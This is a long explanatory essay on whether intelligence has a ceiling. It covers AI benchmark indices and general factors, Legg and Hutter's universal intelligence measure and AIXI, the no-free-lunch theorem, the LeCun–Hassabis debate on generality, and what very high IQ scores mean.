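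Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Claude Fable 5 reached 162.5 in June 2026, according to Epoch AI. The zero point is arbitrary, because adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, so we can't say that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, because the size of the intervals on both scales comes from modelling assumptions.

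### Starting from a list of abilities

Other researchers decide in advance which abilities to measure. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that can match or exceed the cognitive range and skill of a well-educated adult. They base their list of abilities on the CHC model. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), they started with 16 broad human abilities, dropped six physical or sensory ones, and formed ten domains from the rest.

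Each domain counts for 10% of the total. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks in two domains and zero in long-term memory storage, the ability to retain new information. In August 2026 the project's website still showed only these two models, though newer systems have overtaken both.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the researchers decide how to weight and combine the domains. The total is fairly sensitive to these choices. GPT-5 would score 52% if memory storage counted twice, and 63% if that domain were left out. The ten separate scores are more informative than the total and don't depend on the weights.

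Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, describe tasks and models on the same scales. Their method uses 18 rubrics, according to the abstract of the later *Nature* version, reproduced by the Living Library. Each rubric is a written scale for how much a task demands of one ability. For example, a question about an obscure enzyme might demand a lot of knowledge and little reasoning, while a logic puzzle might demand the reverse. The method works out how a model's success changes as each demand rises, and uses the resulting profile to predict whether the model will succeed on new tasks. Microsoft, one of the institutions involved, says in *ADeLe* that the method also links failures to specific weaknesses, which an average score can't do.

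A profile of this kind describes a model by the tasks it can handle, so, unlike a factor, it doesn't require models to differ from one another. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the conflicting factor counts partly to tests that cover too few abilities. It adds that AI may need different tests from people, as children need different tests from adults. The 18 rubrics are also a choice, like the broad abilities of the CHC model.

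### Why one dimension can dominate when abilities are separable

The scores in *A Definition of AGI* suggest where the general factor may come from. GPT-5 scored higher than GPT-4 in seven of the ten domains and the same in the other three. If most new models improve on most old ones in this way, scores on different benchmarks will correlate, whatever caused the improvement.

Epoch AI describes two possible causes. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on all tasks, so improving it makes a model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated and must be improved separately, but developers improve them all because customers want models with many skills. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

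A little algebra shows why. Suppose that a model's score on benchmark $j$ is $s + u_j$, where $s$ reflects the developer's overall effort (the size of the model, the amount of data, the money spent on training) and $u_j$ reflects work on that one skill. Let all of these vary independently, with the same variance for every $u_j$. The correlation between any two benchmarks is then

$$r = \frac{\text{Var}(s)}{\text{Var}(s) + \text{Var}(u)},$$

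and with $n$ benchmarks the largest component captures a share of the variance equal to

$$\frac{1 + (n-1)\,r}{n}.$$

If the variance of $s$ is four times that of each $u_j$, the correlation is 0.8, and with twelve benchmarks the largest component captures 82% of the variance. These figures are close to Zhu's, even though developers in this example could improve any one of the twelve skills without affecting the others. Among models with similar budgets, $s$ would vary less. If its variance were half that of each $u_j$, the correlation would be 0.33 and the largest component would capture 39%.

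Overall effort seems to explain much of the pattern. In Ilić and Gignac's data, the general factor correlated at 0.54 with a model's number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. In Zhu's data, release date explained about half the variance in the dominant factor. Epoch AI notes in *Benchmark scores are well correlated* that models released years apart perform differently on almost any task, which raises correlations across long periods. It finds a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different ones, so even quite different skills have improved together.

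Correcting for these trends weakens the general factor without removing it. When Zhu adjusted for release date, the dominant factor's share of the variance common to the benchmarks fell from 75% to 60%, though the data are compatible with anything from a slight rise to a fall of 33 points. Zhu also summarises an analysis by Ryan Kearns, who adjusted for model scale on another leaderboard and found that the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. The remaining general factor could reflect a deep general ability, or the fact that, at any given date, some companies have more money and better researchers than others.

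The choice of benchmarks has a similar effect. People tend to build benchmarks for skills that developers are pursuing, such as coding and mathematics, and developers then train their models on similar material. Skills that no company wants to sell rarely appear in the data, so we can't tell whether they would have improved with the rest. Epoch AI suggests looking at a benchmark that measures something unusual, but outsiders can't be sure what counts as unusual because they don't know what the models were trained on.

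The correlations also depend on which models are sampled. AlphaGo was superhuman at the board game Go and could do nothing else. If half the sample were specialists like this, each in a different field, the correlations would be much weaker. Epoch AI takes the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

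### Uneven profiles behind a high correlation

One component can explain most of the variation in AI models' test scores even when some skills barely correlate. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), the largest component accounts for 90% of the variance in 19 models' scores on five benchmarks. Yet one of the five, a programming test, has a correlation of only 0.04 with a hard test of general knowledge that was not among them. Some of the paper's correlations are based on as few as five models, so the exact figure is unreliable.

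Even a perfect correlation can hide a very uneven profile, because it compares models only with each other. These scores are invented:

| | Science questions | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 10 |
| Model B | 80 | 20 |
| Model C | 90 | 30 |
| Person | 60 | 95 |

Across the three models, the correlation is exactly 1, so one dimension completely describes their differences. But every model scores higher than the person on science and much lower on puzzles, so adding the person to the sample changes the correlation to −0.62.

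Real data show the same problem. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, adds groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, to Epoch's index. Most people solve certain abstract puzzles almost perfectly but do little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite. No single ranking can fit both patterns. To put people and models on one scale, the researchers had to leave out eight benchmarks that people find easy. They then fitted four separate scales for abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks and older question-answering tests.

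In late August 2026, the best models were ahead of every human group on scientific knowledge. On a test of hazardous chemistry knowledge, the best model scored 81% and human experts scored 43%. On abstract puzzles, the best models were behind every human group except average adults. The science result mostly reflects breadth of recall, as the researchers say, and doesn't show that the models are better scientists. The puzzle result is less certain. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, so the analysis needed extra assumptions, and four of its ten runs put the best models below even average adults.

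A model can do well on the ECI and still fail almost completely on a single benchmark, such as ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro, a stronger version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, set a new record on the ECI. That spring, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 0.43% for GPT-5.5.

### Why the count can't reveal a maximum

Factor studies summarise well how current language models differ, and they help to predict scores on benchmarks that a model hasn't taken. But they don't measure how much better models could become. If every model gained 20 points on every benchmark, without any reaching 100%, the correlations would stay the same, because a correlation depends only on how far each score lies from the average. The number of factors and the share of variance behind each one would stay the same too. A study could therefore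 find one dominant dimension whether the models were close to the limit or far below it.

The ECI can't be used to find a limit either. Epoch AI notes that it has no maximum value, like chess ratings. This is because its S-shaped curve reaches 100% only if capability is infinite. The same formula would give an endless scale even for a benchmark of tic-tac-toe positions, where no machine could do better than a careful person.

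## Whether the list of possible abilities is finite, and whether one system can have them all

Tests and benchmarks can only reveal abilities that somebody thought to measure, so they can't show whether the list of possible abilities is finite. To answer that, we need to separate abilities from tasks. "Multiply 34 by 182" and "multiply 35 by 182" are different tasks. There are infinitely many like them, but a child who learns long multiplication can do any of them, given enough paper and time.

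### How one ability can serve endless tasks

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, compares two rulebooks for answering multiplication questions. One is a table of answers. It needs 100 entries to cover every pair of one-digit numbers, a million to cover numbers of up to three digits, and 10<sup>20</sup> to cover numbers of up to ten digits. No finite table can cover them all. The other rulebook contains the method of long multiplication, which fits on a page and doesn't get longer as the numbers do. Choi turns the contrast into a formula for "intelligence density":

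$$\mathcal{I} = \frac{\log_2 N}{C}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of independent answers a system can give, and $C$ is the length in bits of a complete description of the system. As the numbers get longer, the density of the method rises without limit, because $N$ grows while $C$ stays the same. The density of ever larger tables falls towards zero. Choi says that a system knows a subject only if its density rises without limit.

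The formula ranks minds poorly, since it rates a single logic gate as denser than a human brain. But the contrast between the two rulebooks explains why a finite list of abilities can be enough for an endless list of tasks.

No finite set of abilities covers every possible task. For example, no program can predict every sequence of 0s and 1s that some other program can predict. Given any program that predicts the next digit, we can construct a sequence that defeats it by running the program, making the next digit the opposite of its prediction, and repeating. The program gets every digit wrong, but a second program could predict the sequence perfectly by running the first one and reversing its answers. We can defeat the second program with a sequence built the same way, which a third program could predict, and so on forever.

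If each sequence built to defeat a predictor takes a separate ability to predict, the list of abilities is infinite and no system can have them all. But nobody is worse off for being unable to predict such a sequence. Whether the infinite part of the list matters depends on how much weight we give each task.

### A score over every possible environment

The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a set of weights. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment can be a game, a maze or anything else that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. The agent's score is

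$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi.$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- $\pi$ is the agent, a rule for choosing the next action given everything that has happened so far.
- $\mu$ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible observation and reward.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
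- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$.
- $K(\mu)$ is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The length depends on the *reference machine*, the computer for which the program is written.

In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two fair coins will land heads. If the available rewards add up to 1, $V$ is 0.5 for an agent that always guesses one head and 0.25 for an agent that always guesses two. If the shortest program for the game is 20 bits long, the game adds 0.5 × 2<sup>−20</sup>, about half a millionth of a point, to the better agent's score. Each additional bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count the most.

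It might seem that an agent could earn an unlimited score from infinitely many environments. To see why it can't, imagine writing a program by tossing a fair coin for each bit and stopping as soon as the bits form a complete program. The chance of producing a particular program of length $l$ is $2^{-l}$. No valid program on the reference machine is the beginning of a longer one, so each run of coin tosses produces at most one program. The chances of all the programs therefore add up to at most 1. Since no $V$ exceeds 1 either,

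$$\Upsilon(\pi) \le \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \le 1.$$

Suppose, for simplicity, that the environments have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. An agent that scores perfectly in the first ten and zero in all the others has a total of about 0.999. Mastering the infinitely many others would add less than 0.001. The total score can therefore have a maximum even if the list of tasks is endless.

An agent with a score of 0.999 may still have much to gain, because the score weights environments by their simplicity, regardless of their importance. If a realistic simulation of drug design takes at least 1,000 bits to describe, its weight is at most about 10<sup>−301</sup>, so two agents could have practically the same score even if only one could design a drug. Legg and Hutter accept similar consequences. They expect Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov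 in 1997, to score below a very simple program that records which actions have brought rewards and usually repeats them.

AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter had defined earlier, has the highest score. It considers every computable environment that fits its experience, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and takes the action with the greatest expected future reward. Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in every case, but in principle a computer could get as close to its score as we like. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses a version of the measure in which later rewards count for less. Under that version, a computer could do almost as well as AIXI by storing a table of AIXI's responses to every possible history for the first several steps and acting arbitrarily after that, though the table would be far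 too big to build.

### The choice of reference machine

The same environment can have a short program on one reference machine and a long one on another. Translating between the two machines adds a fixed number of bits, so changing the machine can multiply or divide an environment's weight by a large constant. Legg and Hutter recognised that this could change how agents rank, but expected the effect to be small for capable agents and simple machines.

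Leike and Hutter proved that the effect has no such limit in general. They describe an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows a particular routine, but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. On a suitably chosen reference machine, this environment has a very short program and therefore a very large weight. An AIXI that uses that machine will keep to the routine unless the routine yields almost no reward, so it never learns that other actions are safe. If the routine is bad enough, this AIXI scores close to the minimum on the original measure.

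They can also keep AIXI the same and change the measure. Suppose an environment with a weight of 0.999 gives no reward if the agent begins with AIXI's first action, and full reward if it begins with any other. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, while every agent that begins differently scores at least 0.999. In the same way, any agent that a computer could run, even one that does nothing, scores close to the top under some reference machine.

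Leike and Hutter call these contrived reference machines unnatural, but to exclude them, we have to define which machines are natural. One proposal is to allow only machines with a short translation to some ordinary machine, but then we need to choose the ordinary machine. Another was to rank machines by how easily others can simulate them, but that calculation turned out to have no stable answer. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) contains only a partial solution, a condition that any class of natural machines would have to meet.

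Whichever machine we choose, no agent scores more than 1, so the maximum is still finite despite the objection. But the objection does mean that we can't use the measure to find out how far humans are from that maximum. Erik Hoel of The Intrinsic Perspective thinks that even Einstein would score low, because people are bad at most possible problems, such as instantly spotting two pixels of the same colour on a television screen. But the score is a weighted sum in which a few simple problems can outweigh all the rest, so being bad at most problems doesn't necessarily mean a low score. Legg and Hutter expected people to do well in extremely simple environments but didn't know how they would do in others.

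### Universal computers and universal minds

Some people argue that no mind could be of a higher kind than ours, because human brains are already universal. In 1936 the logicians Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently defined what a step-by-step procedure can calculate, and their definitions turned out to be equivalent. Turing also described a *universal* machine, which can run any program that any other computer can run. A laptop is universal in this sense, apart from its limited memory. So is a person with a pencil and unlimited paper, who can follow any program one instruction at a time.

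In his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, the physicist David Deutsch calls people "universal explainers", meaning that a person can in principle understand anything that has an explanation. On his view, an alien or an AI might think faster or remember more, but we could in principle understand any thought it had.

Even if all this is true, Kelly points out in The Technium that the equivalence between computers assumes unlimited time and memory, which no real computer has. He adds that in real life, time can be a matter of life and death. He uses this point to argue that silicon will never run human-like minds well, but it equally undermines the idea that universality keeps other minds from far surpassing humans. A laptop can carry out a billion simple steps in less than a second. A person doing one step per second, day and night, would need about 32 years to do the same, and more than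 two million years to reproduce a day of the laptop's work.

Universality also concerns which programs a machine could run, not whether it has a good program or could find one. A home computer from the 1980s with enough storage could run a modern chess engine, very slowly, but someone would have to write the engine first. A person could work through the engine's instructions on paper and produce excellent moves without understanding the moves. Deutsch would say that the person could also come to understand them, given time, but even if he is right, that may take longer than a human life.

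Universality does little to limit the differences between minds. If human brains are universal, then an average student and a great mathematician both have universal brains, yet the mathematician will prove theorems that the student never will. A larger gap between a person and a machine would be just as compatible with universality.

Kelly also claims that two systems can think in equivalent ways only if they are made of equivalent material. The blogger Kaura, answering Kelly and Hoel in *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, replies that although a program may run at different speeds on different materials, this doesn't tell us which material will be faster. A program written for silicon also needn't imitate a brain in every detail. Kaura then points to what Bostrom calls a *speed superintelligence*, a mind that needn't reason much better than the smartest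 people but runs far faster. At a thousand times human speed, it would do a year's thinking in under nine hours. It would not be a higher kind of mind in Deutsch's sense, but people might still be unable to keep up with it.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Hoel supports his case against superintelligence with a theorem that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. It concerns methods of searching. Imagine a finite number of places, each containing one of a finite number of values. A problem, $f$, is a complete map of which value is where. A method decides where to look next on the basis of what it has found so far, and it never looks in the same place twice. For any two methods $A$ and $B$, and any sequence of results $y_1, \dots, y_m$ from the first $m$ looks,

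$$\sum_f P(y_1,\dots,y_m \mid f, A) = \sum_f P(y_1,\dots,y_m \mid f, B).$$

The sums include every possible map. If all maps are equally likely, every search method, clever or stupid, produces the same results on average.

For example, suppose that a prospector can drill two of three plots of land in a row, and that each plot either has oil or is dry. A "follower" drills plot 1 and, if there is oil, tries the plot next to it. If plot 1 is dry, the follower skips to plot 3. A "contrarian" does the reverse, going to plot 3 after finding oil and to plot 2 after a dry well. There are eight possible maps:

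| Plots with oil | Wells with oil: follower | Wells with oil: contrarian |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | 1 |
| All three | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | **8** | **8** |

The methods tie, as the theorem requires. But oil fields tend to extend across neighbouring plots. If we remove the two maps in which the middle plot differs from both of its neighbours (oil only in plot 2, or only in plots 1 and 3), the follower has seven successes and the contrarian has five, so even this small regularity gives the follower 40% more successes.

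When all maps are equally likely, finding oil in plot 1 gives no information about plots 2 and 3. The theorem therefore describes a world in which nobody can learn anything from experience. In that world, a geologist would do no better than someone who picked plots at random, and no animal would be smarter than any other. As a reader of The Intrinsic Perspective commented, the theorem doesn't stop humans from being better than lizards at a huge variety of problems. It therefore can't rule out a similar gap between us and more capable minds.

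Legg and Hutter had already answered the same objection to their measure. They said the theorem doesn't apply because their measure gives simple environments more weight than complex ones. They accepted that another theorem might limit how well computable agents can do, but knew of none.

Leike and Hutter prove a related result that doesn't require all environments to be equally likely. One agent *dominates* another if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. If two agents behave differently, there is some point at which they choose different actions. Some environment leads them to that point, then gives full reward forever to an agent that makes the first agent's choice and no reward to one that doesn't. The second agent does worse there, so it doesn't dominate the first. Swapping the two agents shows that the first doesn't dominate the second, so no agent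 dominates any other across all computable environments. In this sense no mind could be better than a human at everything, but a human also isn't better at everything than an agent that does nothing.

### Whether a generalist must lose to specialists

Hoel accepts that the theorem is limited by its assumptions and doesn't want to rely on it directly. He proposes a broader "No Free Lunch principle", by which any change that makes a mind better at some problems makes it worse at others. He argues mainly by analogy with evolution. We can describe an organism that survives heat better than deep-sea bacteria, is hardier than a tardigrade (a tiny animal that survives extreme conditions) and hunts better than a pack of orcas, but nothing could be all of these at once. Similarly, he says, no single brain or network could play perfect Go, tell a funny story, bluff at poker, factor huge numbers quickly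 and plan world domination. Kelly had already made the same claim as a rule of engineering. He said it is impossible to optimise every dimension, so a mind that does everything will lose to specialists at each thing.

There is much truth in this, since a system with fixed memory and time can't devote all of them to every task. Hoel also cites an experiment by Togelius and his colleagues, in which no game-playing program did well across a whole range of computer games. In a later note to the essay, however, he admits that individual AI systems have since become good at many tasks. He now expects to see AI as general as a human in his lifetime, though he still thinks superintelligence is impossible.

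The argument compares the generalist with the wrong rivals. An Olympic decathlete would lose the 100 metres to a top sprinter and the shot put to a top shot-putter, but would beat almost everyone else at both. Similarly, a superintelligence only has to outperform humans.

Suppose a mind divides its resources between two skills, and its level in each equals the amount it devotes to that skill. A human with 10 units of resources might reach 5 in both. A machine with 100 units could reach 50 in both. A specialist machine with 100 units would reach 100 in one skill and 0 in the other, so it would beat the general machine at its speciality, as Kelly and Hoel say. But the general machine would be ten times better than the human at both skills. Trade-offs of this kind limit what a mind can do with given resources, but we can't infer from them how many resources a mind can have or how well humans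 use theirs. The reader who brought up lizards suggested that there may well be a boundary beyond which improving one ability always makes another worse, and that humans could be a long way from it.

One of Kaura's replies in *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* is that most possible skills are irrelevant, because what matters is how well a system can predict and influence the actual world. A machine could give up much of what human brains have to do, such as keeping a body alive and managing social relationships, without losing any of that power. Kaura also points out that a machine could switch between ways of thinking to suit the task. If a good memory interferes with creativity, a person has to live with the compromise, but a program could favour memory for one task and creativity for the next. This wouldn't remove every trade-off, since storing both sets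 of skills takes space, but it would make many of them temporary.

Another of Kaura's replies is weaker. Hoel pictures mental abilities as sliders, where moving one up usually moves others down, and mentions savants, who have one extraordinary skill and serious difficulties elsewhere. Kaura objects that abilities in most people correlate positively, and that some savants show no notable weakness. The correlations are real, but they are compatible with trade-offs. Expensive cars tend to be both faster and more comfortable than cheap ones, even though an engineer with a fixed budget has to give up some comfort for speed. Similarly, people could differ in their overall resources while each brain still faced trade-offs. Positive correlations between AI models' benchmark scores are also compatible with trade-offs within each model.

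The evolutionary analogy supports Hoel less than it seems to. As Kaura notes, humans collectively come fairly close to being Hoel's impossible organism. We live in almost every climate, and we could clear a square kilometre of tardigrades if we wanted to, while they couldn't clear it of us. We used a few general abilities to make coats and diving equipment instead of evolving thick fur and gills, much as a pupil uses one method to answer any multiplication question.

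Finally, Hoel argues that specialists will outcompete any general system, so no general system will ever become very capable. Specialist programs do beat general ones at many jobs, but a general system can use specialists. A program that is mediocre at chess could run a chess engine and play as well as the engine, whether we count the combination as one mind or two. And if an AI were better than people at most things, as Kaura says, it would probably also be better at deciding which specialist programs to build.

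### The dispute between LeCun and Hassabis

Two leading AI researchers have recently argued over whether even human intelligence is general. One of them, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, co-wrote *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026), which argues that it isn't. According to the paper, evolution made people good at what mattered for survival, and people feel general only because they can't perceive their blind spots. Its example is Magnus Carlsen, who may be the greatest human chess player of all time but isn't good at chess by the standards of computers.

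LeCun made this case before the paper appeared. Goldfeder and colleagues report that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X in December 2025 that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis holds that human brains are "in fact extremely general", because a brain with enough time, memory and data could learn anything computable. Elon Musk agreed with him.

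Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have neither kind of intelligence, because with limited time, memory and attention they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. Arithmetic supports this. Writing down an arbitrary rule that gives a yes or no answer for every combination of 100 yes-or-no inputs takes a table with 2<sup>100</sup> entries, or about 10<sup>30</sup>. Choi estimates that a brain's connections hold about 10<sup>14</sup> bits, so nearly all such rules are too big to fit in a brain. They are also too big for all the world's computers combined. Goldfeder and colleagues are right that the human share of possible problems is vanishingly small, but so is the share of any machine that anyone could build. Their argument therefore doesn't show whether a machine could be much more capable than a person at the problems that do come up.

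Hassabis also measures AI against human abilities. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial Generative Intelligence may be on horizon in 5-10 years*, he defined AGI in February 2026 as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of humans, including creativity and long-term planning. He called existing systems "jagged" because they can win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad but still make mistakes in elementary mathematics. A system could meet his definition without being able to handle every computable problem, since humans can't either. Much of the dispute is therefore about which meaning of "general" to use.

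They do disagree about engineering. Goldfeder and colleagues cite the no-free-lunch theorem and also argue that if a system divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks, the energy for each task falls towards zero. The energy argument assumes that each task needs a separate share, which isn't true of tasks that draw on the same ability. For example, someone who has learned long multiplication doesn't need to train again for every new pair of numbers.

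Their evidence from machine learning is better. Training a model on several tasks can help when the tasks have a common structure, but can harm performance when they compete for the model's capacity. AlphaFold, a system for predicting the shapes of proteins, owed much of its success to a design and training data meant for that one problem. They conclude that the same AI shouldn't both predict protein shapes and fold laundry. But they allow that a general system might match specialised ones by sending each task to a specialised part of itself. If so, one system could still have a very wide range of abilities.

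In place of AGI, they propose aiming for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that could learn to outperform humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how fast it learns new skills. A system that had learned to outperform people by a wide margin at nearly all of these tasks would meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. LeCun and Hassabis disagree about whether to call human intelligence general, but neither position implies that machines can't go far beyond it.

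## What IQ scores mean at the high end

An IQ score expresses a person's rank among other people as a number, and above a certain score there are no ranks left to express. This limits its use for describing how much smarter than a human a machine could be, though people often use it that way because it puts a number on intelligence and has no official maximum.

### How a rank becomes a number

Psychologists start with a *raw score*, such as the number of questions a person answers correctly. They work out what share of people of the same age scored lower, and then find the point on a normal distribution (the bell curve) that has the same share below it. On most current tests the curve has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115. The result is a *deviation IQ*:

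$$\text{IQ} = 100 + 15\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

Here $p$ is the share of the age group with lower scores, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts that share into a number of standard deviations above or below the mean.

Suppose a woman of 25 and a man of 75 do equally well on a test, each answering 50 questions correctly. She did better than 84% of people her age, which puts her one standard deviation above the mean, so her IQ is 115. He did better than 95% of people his age, so his IQ is 125.

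IQ scores compare people with one another, so they can't show how close humans are to any limit. In many countries, raw scores rose for most of the twentieth century by the equivalent of roughly three IQ points per decade, a trend known as the Flynn effect. Each time publishers revised their tests, they set the average back to 100. They would do the same if everyone became a far better reasoner.

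The normal curve also fixes how rare each score is:

| IQ | Standard deviations above the mean | People at or above this score | Expected number among 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 2 | 1 in 44 | 182 million |
| 145 | 3 | 1 in 741 | 10.8 million |
| 160 | 4 | 1 in 31,600 | 253,000 |
| 175 | 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 2,300 |
| 195 | 6.33 | 1 in 8.3 billion | 1 |
| 200 | 6.67 | 1 in 76 billion | 0.1 |

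A 15-point difference in IQ corresponds to a much larger difference in rarity at higher scores. A score of 145 is 17 times as rare as 130, while 175 is 110 times as rare as 160.

Among about 8 billion people, the highest-ranked person would score near 195. A score of 200 would mean ranking first among 76 billion people, which is impossible when only 8 billion are alive, just as nobody can be in the top 1% of a class of ten. The figure of 195 depends on the size of the population, not on brains. If only 8 million people were alive, the top score would be near 177, even if the best of them were as capable as anyone living now.

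### Why measurement fails before the ranks run out

No test can identify the smartest person in the world, or even rank people reliably at 160. Publishers establish the ranks by *norming* a test, which means giving it to a sample of people who resemble the population. The fifth edition of the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children, published in 2014, was normed on 2,200 children, 200 at each year of age from 6 to 16. In a sample that size, we would expect about three children to score 145 or above and 0.07 to score 160 or above. Because children are ranked against others their age, the publisher would need to test about 31,600 children of the same age to expect one at 160 or above.

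The test gives scores up to 160 because publishers fit smooth curves to children's actual scores and extend those curves beyond the data. A score of 160 therefore means something like the child did about as well as the test allows.

A test may also have too few hard questions to distinguish between the highest scorers. Mensa Norway's *IQ Test*, which is free and online, gives people 25 minutes to solve 35 visual puzzles and reports only IQs between 85 and 145. Everyone who solves all 35 gets 145, however many harder puzzles they could have solved. Scores also depend partly on luck, because each puzzle has six possible answers and wrong answers aren't penalized. Someone who guesses at random on three puzzles has a 42% chance of getting at least one right.

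Even a good test has some random error. The full score on the children's Wechsler test has a reliability of about 0.96, which corresponds to a standard error of 3 points, so the score is usually within 6 points of the child's true level. For a child who scores 100, that range runs from beating 34% of children to beating 66%. For a child who scores 145, it runs from a level that 1 in 215 children reach to one that 1 in 3,000 reach. The error is probably larger than 3 points at the top, because few questions are hard enough to separate very able children.

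At high scores, these errors mostly inflate the score. On the normal curve, about 14 times as many people have a true score of 155 as 165. Someone who scores 160 is therefore much more likely to be a person with a true score of 155 who had a good day than one with a true score of 165 who had a bad day. This effect is called *regression to the mean*, and it grows with distance from the average. If two IQ tests correlate at 0.8, people who score 115 on one will average 112 on the other, while people who score 160 will average 148.

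### Where scores above 200 come from

Reported IQs above 200 usually come from an older kind of score, the *ratio IQ*. Early in the twentieth century, the French psychologists Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon described a child's performance as a *mental age*, the age at which an average child does equally well. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) traces the term "intelligence quotient" to William Stern, who in 1912 divided mental age by actual age. Psychologists later multiplied the result by 100, so a five-year-old who does as well as an average ten-year-old has a ratio IQ of 200.

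The American columnist Marilyn vos Savant became famous for an IQ of 228. By her account, she took a Stanford-Binet test at the age of ten and reached a mental age of 22 years and 10 months. Her mental age divided by her actual age, multiplied by 100, gives 228. The score described how far ahead of her age she was as a child. It was never meant as a score on the deviation scale, where 228 would correspond to about 1 person in 140 quadrillion. Guinness dropped its record for the highest IQ in 1990.

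Ratio IQs don't work for adults, because average performance on most reasoning tests stops rising in early adulthood. If it stopped rising at 20, an average 40-year-old would have a mental age of 20 and an IQ of 50. David Wechsler avoided this problem in 1939 by scoring adults according to their rank among people of similar age, and the Stanford-Binet adopted such scores, called deviation IQs, in 1960.

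Some modern scores above 160 come from *extended norms*, which the publisher of the fourth edition of the children's Wechsler test issued in 2008 for gifted children who had reached the top of the ordinary scale. These norms raised the maximum score from 160 to 210. They give credit for extra correct answers, which helps distinguish children who would otherwise have the same score. The normal curve implies that a child who scores 210 is 1 in 9 trillion, but no sample could establish that.

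### Why "twice the IQ" is empty

The ratio between two IQ scores depends on the scale psychologists chose, so scores of 140 and 70 do not show that one person is twice as intelligent as the other. If psychologists had chosen a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, the same two people, with the same abilities, would score 767 and 300, and the ratio would be 2.6. With a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, they would score 2.67 and −2, and the ratio would be negative.

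Ratios of IQ scores are also meaningless because the scale has no true zero. An IQ of 0 is simply the score 6.67 standard deviations below the mean, as rare as an IQ of 200. Even differences in IQ have no fixed size in terms of ability, because IQ is an ordinal scale, based only on rank. If we squared every raw score, the gaps between the best performers would grow much larger, but everyone would keep the same rank and therefore the same IQ.

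An IQ score shows where a person stands relative to a population, so a score of 200 does not mean twice the intelligence of a score of 100. A participant in an online discussion of how widely human ability varies overlooked this when he argued that nobody could be more than about twice as intelligent as the average person. He reasoned that intelligence follows a normal distribution, and that the most extreme person in a population of our size lies about 6.4 standard deviations above the mean. At 15 points per standard deviation, that person would have an IQ of 196, or about twice the average of 100.

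The figure of 6.4 standard deviations above the mean is roughly correct, but it doesn't show that the person is twice as intelligent as average, because the ratio depends on the scale. On a scale with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, the same person would score 1,140, which is 2.3 times the average. On a scale with a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 15, the score would be only 1.1 times the average. The normal distribution of IQs doesn't justify the ratio either, because test publishers impose that distribution when they convert ranks into IQs.

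An opponent in the same discussion made a similar mistake. He said the gap in chess ability between Magnus Carlsen and the median person was 10 to 1,000 times the gap between the median person and a dull one. He gave no unit for measuring either gap, though he may be right that the first is bigger.

The narrow-range view has better evidence from abilities that do have a true zero, such as running speed or the number of digits a person can repeat from memory. Wechsler collected such measurements in his 1935 book *The Range of Human Capacities*. He found that even near the extremes of a group of a thousand people, the best were usually only two or three times as good as the worst. This is evidence that people are built alike. But a moderate advantage in memory or reasoning may decide whether someone can solve a problem at all, so people's achievements need not differ by the same factor.

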